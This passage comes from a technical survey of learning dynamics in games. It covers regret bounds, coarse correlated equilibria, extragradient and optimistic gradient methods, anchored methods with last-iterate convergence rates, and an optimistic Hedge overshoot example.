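and the last sum is nonnegative. The strong gap of the average is therefore at most R̂_T/T, although the weak and strong gaps of a given profile can now be far apart. This covers Cournot competition when the price is a − b(x_1 + … + x_N), where firm i's part of F is its unit cost minus a, plus b times the sum of total output and its own output.

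For Cournot markets, ordinary regret is enough to bound the total gap. Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009) introduced socially concave games, in which some positively weighted sum of the players' losses is convex in the whole profile and each player's loss is concave in the others' strategies. With equal weights, the argument applies Jensen's inequality twice. Suppose each player i considers switching to some p_i. By concavity, their loss against the opponents' averages is at least their average loss against what the opponents actually played. By the definition of regret, that is at least their own average loss minus R_i/T. Summing over players and using the convexity of the total loss at x̄_T gives

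total gap of x̄_T ≤ (R_1 + … + R_N)/T.

In linear Cournot competition, each firm's loss is linear in its rivals' output, and the total loss is b times the square of total output plus a linear term, so both conditions hold. The weights also let the result cover markets in which one firm's output moves the price more than another's, where monotonicity can fail. The result holds for any no-regret rule, whereas simple best responses can diverge in the same market, as Even-Dar and colleagues point out. Shi and Zhang (2019), in *No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games*, go further and show that the quantities the firms actually choose converge to the unique equilibrium, in a sense they call convergence in measure.

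### Nonlinear gradient fields

For a general monotone game, we have to convert the weak gap into a strong gap. Suppose F is Lipschitz with constant L, X has diameter D, and x̄ has weak gap ε. Take any y in X and test the weak gap at p = x̄ + θ(y − x̄), a small fraction θ of the way from x̄ to y. Since x̄ − p = θ(x̄ − y),

θ⟨F(p), x̄ − y⟩ ≤ ε.

The gradients F(x̄) and F(p) differ by at most LθD, so replacing one with the other changes the inner product by at most LθD². Dividing by θ gives

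⟨F(x̄), x̄ − y⟩ ≤ ε/θ + LθD².

Setting θ = √(ε/L)/D balances the two terms, so the strong gap is at most 2D√(Lε) whenever ε ≤ LD². *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) proves the exact case, ε = 0, by using the same displaced point and letting θ shrink to zero.

A weak gap of order T^(−1/2) thus certifies a strong gap of order only T^(−1/4), so halving the certified error takes sixteen times as many rounds rather than four times as many. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020) recall in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* that averages of optimistic gradient play converge at rate 1/T. By the same conversion, a weak gap of that order certifies a strong gap of order T^(−1/2).

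Even the constant in this conversion is the best possible. Take one player with loss ½Lx² on the interval from z − D to z, where 0 < z ≤ D. At the point z the weak gap is Lz²/4 and the strong gap is LzD, which equals 2D√(Lε) exactly. But F is linear here, so a low-regret run would still have an average with a small strong gap. A run with the poor rate needs a nonlinear F, and two players are enough to build one. Let both strategies lie in [−1, 1], with losses

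ℓ_1 = ½x₁² + 2x₁|x₂| and ℓ_2 = ½x₂².

The gradient field is F(x) = (x₁ + 2|x₂|, x₂). If two profiles differ by Δ₁ and Δ₂ in their coordinates, the monotonicity inner product is at least (|Δ₁| − |Δ₂|)², so the game is monotone. Its only equilibrium is (0, 0). Suppose player 2 alternates between d and −d, while player 1 always plays −2d, which is a best response to both. The average profile over an even number of rounds is (−2d, 0), but −2d is not player 1's best response to 0.

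| Quantity | Formula | Value for d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret per round, both players | ½d² | 0.005 |
| Linearized regret per round | d² | 0.01 |
| Weak gap of the average | d² | 0.01 |
| Total gap of the average | 2d² | 0.02 |
| Strong gap of the average | 2d + 4d² | 0.24 |

With d = T^(−1/4), the linearized regret is √T, the order that mirror descent guarantees, and the strong gap is more than 2T^(−1/4). So in monotone games, linearized regret of order √T does not by itself guarantee that the strong gap shrinks faster than T^(−1/4). The weak gap in this example is also twice the ordinary regret per round, so the bound at the start had to use linearized regret.

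I would not read this as a prediction for mirror descent, since with exact gradients player 2 would simply move toward 0.

The total gap in the example is also far smaller than the strong gap. Player 1 can gain only 2d² by moving, because their loss eventually rises again, whereas the strong gap extrapolates the gradient at −2d to the edge of the set. The example does not settle whether the total gap is always of the same order as regret per round in monotone games.

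### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Without monotonicity, we can no longer replace F(x_t) by F(p). We still know that the average of ⟨F(x_t), x_t − p⟩ over the whole run is small for every p. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides et al., 2025) studies distributions over profiles that likewise satisfy the equilibrium inequality in expectation, and shows how to find them in polynomial time even when F is not monotone.

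In a finite game, the corresponding notion is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player can lower their expected loss by committing to one fixed action before the draw while the others follow the draw. In an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, committing lowers a player's expected loss by at most ε. A correlated equilibrium is stricter because it also rules out gains from deviating after seeing one's own drawn action. The empirical distribution of play is the distribution of joint actions obtained by picking one of the T rounds at random and drawing each player's action from their strategy in that round. Player i's gain from committing to the best fixed action is exactly R_i/T, so if every player has low regret, the empirical distribution is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in any finite game.

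Averaging each player's strategy separately discards the correlation between the players' strategies. This is harmless in two-player zero-sum games, where MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, shows that the marginal strategies of an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) shows that the marginal strategies of a coarse correlated equilibrium also form a Nash equilibrium in some polymatrix games whose state changes over time.

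In other games the separate averages can be poor strategies. Suppose two friends each earn 1 if they go to the same one of two cafés. Each can walk for free or take a taxi that costs 0.1. They alternate between the cafés, always together and always by taxi, and earn 0.9 per round. If one of them had gone to the same café every round while the other alternated, they would have met only half the time, and that person would have earned at most 0.5 per round. Both therefore have negative regret. Yet taking the taxi is strictly worse than walking whatever the other does, and both average strategies put all their weight on the taxi. Cai and Zheng cite the same weakness, that a coarse correlated equilibrium may put all its weight on strictly dominated actions.

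### Shapley's game

The friends followed a script, but ordinary learning rules also produce averages that stay away from Nash equilibrium. Shapley's 1964 example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both get nothing in a tie. In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random and earn 1 on average. Shapley used the game to show that fictitious play can fail to converge.

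Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues prove in *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria* that averaged play also fails to converge under Hedge with fixed step sizes and exact payoffs. If both players use the same step size, this happens whenever they start from different strategies. The proof follows the ratio of the two players' probabilities for each action. The difference between the logarithms of the largest and smallest ratios grows every round without bound. Eventually one player puts more than 99.9% probability on an action that the other almost never uses, and from then on both play nearly pure strategies. If one plays paper and the other rock, the loser switches to scissors, then the new loser switches to rock, and so on, without a tie. Hedge responds to cumulative payoffs, so each switch has to overcome a longer history than the last. The paper shows that the time spent on an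 action grows by a factor of at least 1.8 from one stage to the next.

We can calculate how far the averages swing in an idealized cycle where players switch as soon as another action has a higher cumulative payoff. Each pair of actions lasts about 2.5 times as long as the previous pair. When a player switches, about 85% of their average strategy is on the action they are leaving, compared with a third in equilibrium. Their average payoff at that moment, about 1.28, equals what their best fixed action would have earned, so they have no regret. They also earn more than in equilibrium because they never tie.

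An exception occurs when players start with identical strategies and use equal, moderate step sizes. Play itself then converges to the equilibrium exponentially fast. But Daskalakis and colleagues show that random draws of the opponent's actions push play away from equilibrium wherever it starts.

Mirror descent is uncoupled in the sense of Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), meaning that no player's adjustment depends on the other players' payoff functions. Their paper, *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proves that no smooth uncoupled rule in continuous time can guarantee that play converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. The theorem does not apply to special families such as two-player zero-sum games, because there a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's.

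## Smooth saddle-point problems with exact gradients

In the game xy, simultaneous gradient steps spiral outward because each player responds to the opponent's strategy at the start of the step. Korpelevich's extragradient method (1976) and Popov's optimistic gradient method (1980) avoid this by evaluating the gradient at a predicted next point. Both converge in every monotone game whose gradient field F is L-Lipschitz. The first rates for the strategies actually played appeared in 2020, and they are slower than the rates for the averages.

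Gradients are exact throughout, and strategies are unconstrained unless stated otherwise. D is the distance from the starting profile x_1 to an equilibrium x*.

### Looking one step ahead

Extragradient uses two gradients per round. The players take a trial step, measure the gradient there, go back to x_t and use the new gradient for the real step:

w_t = x_t − ηF(x_t), x_{t+1} = x_t − ηF(w_t).

Suppose play in the game xy is at (1, 0) and η = 0.1. An ordinary gradient step leads to (1, 0.1), at distance 1.005 from equilibrium. Extragradient uses that point only as a trial, and takes the real step from (1, 0) with the gradients computed there. Because y is positive at the trial point, the first player lowers x, and the real step leads to (0.99, 0.1), at distance 0.995.

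From a general point (x, y), the real step leads to

((1 − η²)x − ηy, (1 − η²)y + ηx).

The sideways movement raises the squared distance by a fraction η², just as in a gradient step, but the factor 1 − η² on both coordinates lowers it by a fraction of about 2η². Each round therefore multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. After 100 rounds with η = 0.1, the distance to equilibrium has fallen by about 39%.

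Extragradient approximates the proximal point method, in which players use the gradient at the point where they will arrive: x_{t+1} = x_t − ηF(x_{t+1}). This requires solving an equation in every round. In the game xy, the proximal point method multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1/(1 + η²) each round, which for η = 0.1 matches extragradient's factor to four decimal places.

The optimistic gradient method saves the second gradient by reusing the previous one:

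x_{t+1} = x_t − 2ηF(x_t) + ηF(x_{t−1}).

The two gradient terms together equal the current gradient plus its latest change, which estimates the next gradient. In the game xy with η below ½, the squared distance to the saddle point is soon multiplied by (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2 each round. For η = 0.1 this factor is 0.9899, compared with 0.9901 for extragradient, which needs twice as many gradients.

The difference between extragradient and the optimistic method matters more in a game than in a computation, because players cannot measure a gradient without playing. They could run extragradient by playing x_t in odd rounds and w_t in even ones, but they would lose the regret guarantee. Suppose a player chooses a number in [−1, 1], starting at 0, and an adversary sets the loss to x in odd rounds and to 0 in even rounds. The gradient used to update x_t is always 0, so the player returns to 0 in every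 odd round, while always playing −1 would have given an average loss of −½ per round. Golowich and colleagues point out this weakness in their paper on multi-player games. The optimistic method avoids it, with regret of order √T against any opponent when its steps shrink like 1/√t.

### One inequality, two rates

Expanding the square in ‖x_{t+1} − p‖² for the extragradient step gives, for every profile p,

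η⟨F(w_t), w_t − p⟩ = ½‖x_t − p‖² − ½‖x_{t+1} − p‖² + ½η²‖F(w_t) − F(x_t)‖² − ½η²‖F(x_t)‖².

The trial step has length η‖F(x_t)‖, so the Lipschitz condition gives ‖F(w_t) − F(x_t)‖ ≤ ηL‖F(x_t)‖. The last two terms therefore sum to at most −½η²(1 − η²L²)‖F(x_t)‖². This bound is negative for η below 1/L, so the step size can stay constant. For mirror descent, the corresponding error term was positive, so η had to shrink as the horizon grew.

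To get a rate for the average, drop the negative term and sum over T rounds. By monotonicity, the mean w̄_T of the trial points satisfies

⟨F(p), w̄_T − p⟩ ≤ ‖x_1 − p‖²/(2ηT).

This is a 1/T bound on the weak gap if p stays within a bounded region, since the gap can be infinite without constraints. In two-player zero-sum games, the same sum also bounds the duality gap. Nemirovski proved the rate in 2004 for mirror-prox, a version of extragradient in which both steps are mirror descent steps with a Bregman divergence. The survey *Smooth Monotone Stochastic Variational Inequalities and Saddle Point Problems* (2022) notes that no method can improve on the order of this rate. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil analyzed both optimistic gradient steps and extragradient in *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019).

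Setting p = x* instead makes the left side nonnegative, and the sum becomes

Σ η²‖F(x_t)‖² ≤ D²/(1 − η²L²).

At least one of the T rounds must therefore have a residual of order D/(η√T) or less, which bounds the best iterate. The bound on the sum of squared residuals also allows all T residuals to be of order 1/√T, and in some games the last residual is of that order.

### The component that barely shrinks

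After a change of coordinates, every bilinear game splits into independent copies of xy with payoffs νx_jy_j, where the numbers ν are the singular values of the payoff matrix. In each component, extragradient behaves as it does in the game xy with step size ην, so each round multiplies the component's squared size by

1 − η²ν² + η⁴ν⁴.

A component with a small ν therefore shrinks slowly, but it also contributes little to the residual, because its gradient is only ν times its size. If it starts at size D, its residual after T rounds is about νD·exp(−½η²ν²T). This is largest at ν = 1/(η√T), where it is about 0.61D/(η√T). Components with much larger ν have mostly decayed by round T, and those with much smaller ν have small gradients throughout.

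The average avoids this. As with plain gradient steps in the game xy, the steps add up to the total change in play, and F is linear, so

F(w̄_T) = (x_1 − x_{T+1})/(ηT).

The iterates never get further from equilibrium than where they started, so the residual of the average is at most 2D/(ηT) for every ν. A slow component keeps much of its size but rotates around the equilibrium, so positions on opposite sides cancel in the average. The table shows four separate games after 10,000 rounds, each with η = ½, L = 1 and a starting point at distance 1 from equilibrium.

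| Singular value ν, also the starting residual | Residual of the last iterate | Residual of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0020 | 0.00038 |
| 0.02 | 0.0121 | 0.00011 |
| 0.06 | 0.0007 | 0.00020 |
| 0.2 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00020 |

In the second row, play has circled the equilibrium almost 16 times and is still at 61% of its starting distance. In the last row, the average is far worse than the last iterate because it still includes the early rounds.

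For any fixed bilinear game with an invertible payoff matrix, the last iterate converges exponentially and eventually becomes more accurate than the average. The 1/√T rate describes the worst game for each horizon T, which can change as T grows. After 40,000 rounds, the residual falls to 0.0027 in the game with ν = 0.02 but is still 0.0061 in a game with ν = 0.01.

### The lower bound for stationary methods

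Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, show that the slow component is not peculiar to extragradient. They consider methods that repeat the same update in every round. When F(x) = Ax + b, such a method takes the form

x_{t+1} = C(A)x_t + N(A)b,

where C and N do not change over time. Following Arjevani and colleagues, they call it a 1-stationary canonical linear iterative method, the 1 meaning that each profile depends only on the one before. They also require that the method find the equilibrium of every bilinear game with an invertible A, and that N be a polynomial in A of degree at most k − 1. The second condition corresponds to using up to k gradients per step. Without some such restriction the theorem would be false, since N(A) = −A⁻¹ reaches the equilibrium in one step. Extragradient has k = 2. The class also contains methods with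 several trial steps, and methods that cycle through k step sizes if we count a full cycle as one step.

For every such method and every T, there is a bilinear game in which

‖F(x_T)‖ ≥ LD/(k√(20T)).

The duality gap, measured within distance D of the equilibrium, is at least D times as large. For extragradient with L = D = 1 and T = 10,000, the bound on the residual is 0.0011, about a tenth of the worst value in the table.

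The proof generalizes the calculation for extragradient. Let every component of the game have the same singular value ν. Each step then multiplies the residual by |q(iν)|, where q is a polynomial of degree at most k. For extragradient, q(s) = 1 − ηs + η²s². Because the method must converge to the equilibrium, C(A) = I + N(A)A, so q(0) = 1. Chebyshev polynomials give the limit on how fast a polynomial of limited degree can drop below 1 as its argument moves away from zero. So for some ν ≥ L/(k√(10T)), at least half of the squared distance to the equilibrium remains after T steps. The squared residual is then at least ½ν²D², which gives the stated bound.

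As the players' strategies rotate around the equilibrium, the payoff moves above and below the value of the game, so it can equal that value even when both players are far from equilibrium. Golowich and colleagues guarantee that the gap between the payoff and the value is of order 1/√T in round T or round 2T, but not necessarily in both.

The theorem is consistent with the 1/T rate of the average because averaging is not a stationary method. Each new running average depends on the previous two, with coefficients such as (t + 1)/(t + 2) that change every round. A stationary method can reproduce the average only by computing many extragradient steps and their mean within one large step. Golowich and colleagues use this construction to show that the factor 1/k in their bound is the best possible for T = 1.

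Varying the coefficients over time does not automatically help. If extragradient varies its step size but keeps it between 0 and 1/L, then in a bilinear game with ν = L/√T, each step leaves that component at no less than 1 − 1/T times its previous size. The duality gap after T rounds is therefore at least LD²/(4√T). A decreasing step size, the usual remedy in convex minimization, does not get the last iterate below this bound.

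Step sizes that change sign do help, as Shugart and Altschuler (2025) show in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*. A plain gradient step in the game xy, with step sizes α and β for the two players, multiplies areas by 1 + αβ, so no sequence of nonnegative steps can contract the plane. Shugart and Altschuler let one player step forward and the other backward by the same amount h, then swap the roles. With h = 0.1, play goes from (1, 0) to (1, −0.1) and then to (0.99, 0), so two rounds multiply the distance by 1 − h². With a fixed h this is about as fast as extragradient. Varying h according to Chebyshev polynomials gives the best last-iterate rate possible for any gradient method on bilinear problems. For general convex-concave payoffs they use a different, randomized schedule and prove a rate only for the best iterate. The method is better suited to computing an equilibrium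 than to describing behaviour, because each player moves in the direction that raises their own loss half of the time.

### Upper bounds for more players and for constraints

To show that extragradient attains the 1/√T rate in nonlinear games too, one must rule out that play reaches a good round and then gets worse. Golowich and colleagues do this under an extra assumption, that the Jacobian of F is also Lipschitz, with constant Λ. After the best round, the squared residual can then grow by a factor of at most 1 + Λ²η²D²/(50T) per round, which compounds to no more than a constant over the whole run. The result is

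‖F(x_T)‖ ≤ 2D/(η√T)

for η up to the smaller of 1/(30L) and 5/(ΛD).

In their multi-player paper, Golowich and colleagues extend the rate to optimistic gradient steps in monotone games with any number of players, again for a constant step size. The proof is harder because the next profile depends on the previous two, and the residual can rise temporarily. They therefore track a corrected residual, whose correction matrices they compute backwards from the end of the run. The bound, 60D/(η√T), has the right order but a very large constant, which they did not try to optimize. At the largest step size the theorem allows, the bound falls below LD, the largest possible initial residual, only after 81 million rounds.

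The lower bound also extends to methods that combine the last p profiles and their gradients with fixed coefficients, including optimistic gradient steps and methods with momentum. This version is weaker because the constant in the 1/√T bound depends on the method and the bound holds only from some round on. If the coefficients may depend on the horizon, the paper proves only a lower bound of order 1/T and leaves open whether a stationary method with such coefficients could do better than 1/√T.

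Golowich and colleagues conjectured that extragradient needed the extra smoothness assumption, but Gorbunov and colleagues proved the same rate without it, using a computer search to find the right combination of inequalities. In 2022, Cai and colleagues extended the result to constrained strategies. They proved that projected extragradient and projected optimistic steps with a constant step size have a last-iterate gap of order 1/√T on every closed convex set. No such worst-case rate was previously known for either method, even in matrix games. The theorem does not cover entropy-based variants such as optimistic Hedge.

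Their proof shows that the tangent residual never rises under extragradient. This amounts to showing that a polynomial of degree four is nonnegative, which can be done by rewriting it as a sum of squares plus terms already known to be nonnegative. A computer found the first such identity, which had degree eight and 27 variables. Adding auxiliary vectors for the force exerted by the constraints later reduced the degree to two. The tangent residual can rise under optimistic steps, so they used the same kind of search to find a modified residual that does not.

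### An anchor removes the separation

Anchoring adds to each step a pull toward the starting profile:

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηF(x_t) + β_t(x_1 − x_t).

Anchoring comes from Halpern's 1967 method for computing fixed points. *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (Sohrabi, You and colleagues, 2026) explains it as an ordinary gradient step in a modified game with gradient field F(x) + μ_t(x − x_1), where μ_t = β_t/η. The modified game is μ_t-strongly monotone, so its gradient steps are drawn toward its equilibrium even in components where the original game only rotates. With a constant μ, play would converge to the modified game's equilibrium instead of the original's, so μ_t has to shrink to zero.

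How wrong is that point? Let x_μ be the equilibrium of the modified game, so that F(x_μ) = μ(x_1 − x_μ). Monotonicity gives ⟨F(x_μ), x_μ − x*⟩ ≥ 0, which means that the triangle with corners x_1, x_μ and x* has an angle of at least 90 degrees at x_μ. The side from x_1 to x* is then the longest, so x_μ is at most D from the start and

‖F(x_μ)‖ ≤ μD.

If β_t falls like 1/t and η stays constant, then μ_t is of order 1/(ηt), and the moving target has a residual of order D/(ηt). This matches the order for the average and again holds for every singular value. The iterates can track the target because the anchor removes a fraction of order 1/t of the old error in every round, including in the slow components. Over T rounds, this shrinks the old error by a factor that is a power of 1/T, whereas without an anchor the component with ν = 1/(η√T) shrinks only by a constant factor.

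To keep play from spiraling outward, Yoon and Ryu (2021) added an anchor, which is a pull toward the starting point, to both steps of extragradient. Their extra anchored gradient method has a last-iterate residual of order 1/T after T iterations. They also proved that no gradient-based method can achieve a better order.

Proofs of such rates usually follow an energy whose main terms are

½t²‖ηF(x_t)‖² + t⟨ηF(x_t), x_t − x_1⟩.

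If this stays below some constant c, the rate follows. Monotonicity implies that the inner product is at least −ηD‖F(x_t)‖. With u = tη‖F(x_t)‖, we get ½u² − uD ≤ c, so u is bounded and the residual is at most a constant divided by ηt.

### Fast convergence without giving up low regret

The extra anchored gradient method still needs a trial gradient, so it shares extragradient's problem with regret. An earlier method with one gradient per round avoided trial points but could ask for gradients outside the strategy set, where nobody can play. In 2023, Cai and Zheng combined the anchor with optimistic steps to obtain the accelerated optimistic gradient method. In round t each player plays

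x_{t+½} = the projection of x_t − ηg_{t−½} + (x_1 − x_t)/(t + 1),

observes the gradient g_{t+½} at that profile, and repeats the calculation with g_{t+½} in place of g_{t−½} to obtain x_{t+1}. Every gradient comes from a profile that the players actually played.

In every smooth monotone game, with any number of players, setting η = 1/(3L) ensures that the tangent residual of the profile played in round T is at most 165L/T times the diameter of the strategy set. Against an adversary, the same update with steps of order 1/√t has regret of at most order √T, which is the best possible order.

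The two guarantees need different step sizes, and a player may not know which situation they are in. Cai and Zheng have each player add up the squared changes in their own gradient. When everyone follows the method in a monotone game, the gradients change less over time, and this sum never exceeds about 14,000 times the squared product of L and the diameter. If a player's sum passes that threshold, they know that the others aren't following the method or that the game is outside the class, and they start to shrink their steps. The players don't need to communicate, but each must know upper bounds on L and the diameter.

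Fast last-iterate convergence also limits dynamic regret, which compares a player's losses with those of the best response in each round. An adversary can make dynamic regret grow linearly in the number of rounds T. In a monotone game, the total gap bounds what any one player could have gained in a round, so dynamic regret is at most the sum of the gaps. Plain optimistic steps give gaps of order 1/√t, which add up to order √T, while adding the anchor gives gaps of order 1/t, which add up to order log T. Over 10,000 rounds, the sum of 1/√t is about 199 and the sum of 1/t is about 9.8.

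For unconstrained games, Sohrabi and colleagues prove a bound with a much smaller constant for a related method that uses one gradient per round. The residual is at most about 16LD/T, which they state as a rate of 1/T² because they measure the squared residual. The bound applies to the base point x_t, but the gradients are taken at x_{t+½}, the points players would play.

### Plain gradient steps with an anchor

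An anchor can also stabilize plain gradient steps, with no trial point and no memory of the last gradient. Ryu, Yuan and Yin proposed this in 2019 and proved rates for the residual that come arbitrarily close to 1/√T without reaching it. Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, closed the gap with the schedule

η_t = 1/(L√(t + γ)), β_t = γ/(t + γ), with γ ≥ 2,

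for which ‖F(x_t)‖² is at most a constant divided by t. An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof on its own and wrote it in the proof language Lean.

Under this schedule, rotation can push play outward by a fraction of about ½η_t²L² per round, or ½/t, while the anchor pulls it back by γ/t. With a constant step, the outward push would not fade and would soon exceed the anchor's pull. But smaller steps give the anchor more weight relative to the gradient. This weight, μ_t = β_t/η_t, is now γL/√(t + γ), so the target itself has a residual of order 1/√t.

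The proof first shows by induction that play stays within √12 D of the equilibrium. It then shows that the distance between consecutive profiles falls like 1/t. Rearranging the update gives

‖F(x_t)‖ ≤ ‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖/η_t + μ_t‖x_1 − x_t‖,

and both terms are of order 1/√t. Ryu and colleagues had modelled the method as a differential equation, whereas the new argument works directly with the discrete steps and takes about three pages.

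Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, extended the result to constrained strategies a short time later. With γ = 2 their bound on the tangent residual is about 223LD/√T. They place the method in a scheme of two independent additions to gradient descent, here with the worst-case order of the last iterate's residual:

| Step | Without an anchor | With an anchor |
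|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Can diverge | 1/√T |
| Extragradient or optimistic | 1/√T | 1/T |

The 1/√T rate in the lower left comes from repeating one fixed update, not from using the last iterate. If the update changes over time in the right way, the last iterate can converge as fast as the average. In nonlinear monotone games, the last iterate has the better guarantee. The average's 1/T rate implies a strong gap of order only 1/√T, as the previous section showed, while the anchored last iterate has a residual of order 1/T and therefore a strong gap of order 1/T. With η = 1/(2L) for extragradient, the accelerated optimistic method's guarantee becomes smaller than extragradient's after about 6,800 rounds.

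## Matrix games with exact payoffs: memory, geometry and playing the average

Projected optimistic gradient steps have a last-iterate gap of order 1/√T in every matrix game. Many researchers expected a similar bound for optimistic Hedge, which uses entropy instead of squared distance. Let ℓ_t(i) be the expected loss of a player's action i in round t. Optimistic Hedge multiplies the probability of action i by exp(−η(2ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_{t−1}(i))), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the same as running Hedge on the total of all past losses with the latest loss counted twice.

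The main attraction of optimistic Hedge is its average. For losses between 0 and 1, d actions and a uniform start, Syrgkanis and colleagues showed that a player's regret is at most

(log d)/η + η Σ‖ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}‖∞² − (1/(4η)) Σ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖₁².

A player's losses change by no more than the opponent's strategy does. If both players set η = ½, each player's middle term is at most the other's last term, so their regrets sum to at most 4 log d. The gap of averaged play is then at most 4 log d / T. If each player has 1,000 actions, this bound is about 0.003 after 10,000 rounds. The corresponding bounds for optimistic gradient steps grow like a power of d.

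### Linear rates with game-dependent constants

Daskalakis and Panageas proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) that optimistic Hedge with a small constant step size converges to the equilibrium in any zero-sum matrix game where the equilibrium is unique. Almost every game meets this condition, because the equilibrium is unique with probability one when the payoffs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Later work removed the uniqueness assumption for matrix games, and Orabona's *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) extended convergence to smooth convex-concave payoffs. None of these theorems gives a convergence rate. The new step in Orabona's proof, found with help from ChatGPT, shows that play cannot settle on the boundary while an unused action would do better.

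Wei, Lee and colleagues gave the first one in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (2020). If the equilibrium is unique, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it to current play converges linearly to zero, so it eventually falls by at least a fixed fraction per round. That fraction depends on δ, the smallest positive probability in the equilibrium. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026), Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues tightened the bound for games whose unique equilibrium uses every action, and explained why it depends on δ.

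They show that each round lowers the divergence by between η²/20 and 5η²/4 times a sum of two variances. Each variance measures how unequal the losses of one player's actions are, weighted by the actions' current probabilities, as in the outward drift of plain Hedge. A player who puts nearly all their probability on one action has almost no variance, however unequal the losses, so the divergence barely falls when play is near the boundary.

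To get a rate, we need to know how close to the boundary play can come. Since the divergence never rises, no action's probability can fall much below exp(−Λ/δ), where Λ is log d₁ + log d₂ for a uniform start with d₁ and d₂ actions. The variances are at least σ² times the square of the smallest current probability times the divergence D_t, where σ is the smallest singular value of the payoff matrix along directions that keep the probabilities summing to one. Together these give

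D_t ≤ 2D_0 exp(−(η²σ²/20) · exp(−2Λ/δ) · t).

Suppose the first player loses (p − 0.1)(q − 0.1) to the second, where p and q are the probabilities that they play their first actions. Then δ = 0.1, σ = ½, and exp(−2Λ/δ) is about 10⁻¹². With the largest step size the theorem allows, about 0.005, the bound takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ rounds to fall below the starting divergence. The earlier bound is worse by a further factor exponential in 1/δ.

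Better analysis cannot remove this dependence, because Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that for every horizon there is a two-by-two game and a range of starting points for which the divergence shrinks by at most a factor of exp(−40η²e^(−1/δ)) per round.

Wei and colleagues also proved a linear rate for optimistic gradient steps, this time without assuming a unique equilibrium. They use a condition called metric subregularity, which requires the incentive to move to grow at least in proportion to the distance from equilibrium. For some κ > 0 and every profile z,

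max over z′ of ⟨F(z), z − z′⟩/‖z − z′‖ ≥ κ × (distance from z to the nearest equilibrium).

Every matrix game satisfies this, as does every bilinear game on polytopes. The constant κ can also be tiny, but the 1/√T bound, which does not depend on κ, still holds. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) also removes the condition number from the linear rate through smoothed analysis, which studies games after a small random perturbation of their payoffs.

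### A two-by-two game that optimistic Hedge overshoots

Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that Optimistic Hedge has no such fallback, using a game with two actions per player. The entries are the first player's losses and the second player's gains, and δ is now a parameter of the game.

| | Left | Right |
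|---|---|---|
| Top | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability of top and q the probability of left. The first player's expected loss is ½ − (1 + δ)q lower from top than from bottom, and the second player's expected payoff is (1 + δ)p − 1 higher from left than from right. Both differences are zero at the only equilibrium, so p = 1/(1 + δ) and q = 1/(2 + 2δ), or about 0.990 and 0.495 for δ = 0.01. Left's advantage over right in a round ranges from −1 to δ, so the second player can learn to avoid left quickly but can return to it only slowly.

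We can follow the run approximately by treating the steps as small. With δ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and a uniform start, it goes through these points:

| Round | p | q | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 130 | 0.990 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 2,600 | 1 − 10⁻³⁰ | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 5,100 | 0.990 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

In the first stage, the second player moves to right because the first player still uses bottom often. This makes top the better action for the first player, and p rises to its equilibrium value.

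From then on left is slightly better than right, but by no more than 0.01 per round. Each round adds at most ηδ = 0.001 to the logarithm of the odds q/(1 − q), which has to rise by about 2.5 to reach equilibrium, so this takes about 2,500 rounds. Top beats bottom throughout, so the first player's total advantage for top keeps growing. By round 2,600 both strategies are close to equilibrium in the ordinary sense, but the odds of top against bottom have reached about 10³⁰ to 1, compared with 100 to 1 in equilibrium.

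In the third stage bottom becomes the better action, but top's accumulated advantage takes another 2,500 rounds to disappear. The first player keeps playing top almost every time, so left remains slightly better for the second player and q rises far past its equilibrium value. By round 5,100 the first player could save about 0.42 per round by switching to bottom.

The theorem shows that for every sufficiently small δ, the gap exceeds a constant independent of δ in some round t ≥ c/(ηδ), where c is a positive constant. In our calculation with δ = 0.001, the overshoot comes after about 51,000 rounds and is just as large. So no bound on the gap of optimistic Hedge's last iterate can tend to zero as T grows while depending only on T and the number of actions. Play still converges in each of these games, through ever smaller swings.

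More actions don't help. Cai and colleagues replace each action with n copies. A player who starts from uniform probabilities treats the copies identically, so play in the larger game matches play in the original, and with entropy the overshoot is the same size.

### Forgetting at the boundary

Cai and colleagues prove the same result for optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader with three other kinds of regularizer: the logarithmic barrier, the Tsallis entropies and the squared Euclidean norm. All these rules compute the next strategy from the sum of past losses, so an advantage built up over 1/δ rounds takes a similar number of rounds to disappear, even if the recent losses all reduce it.

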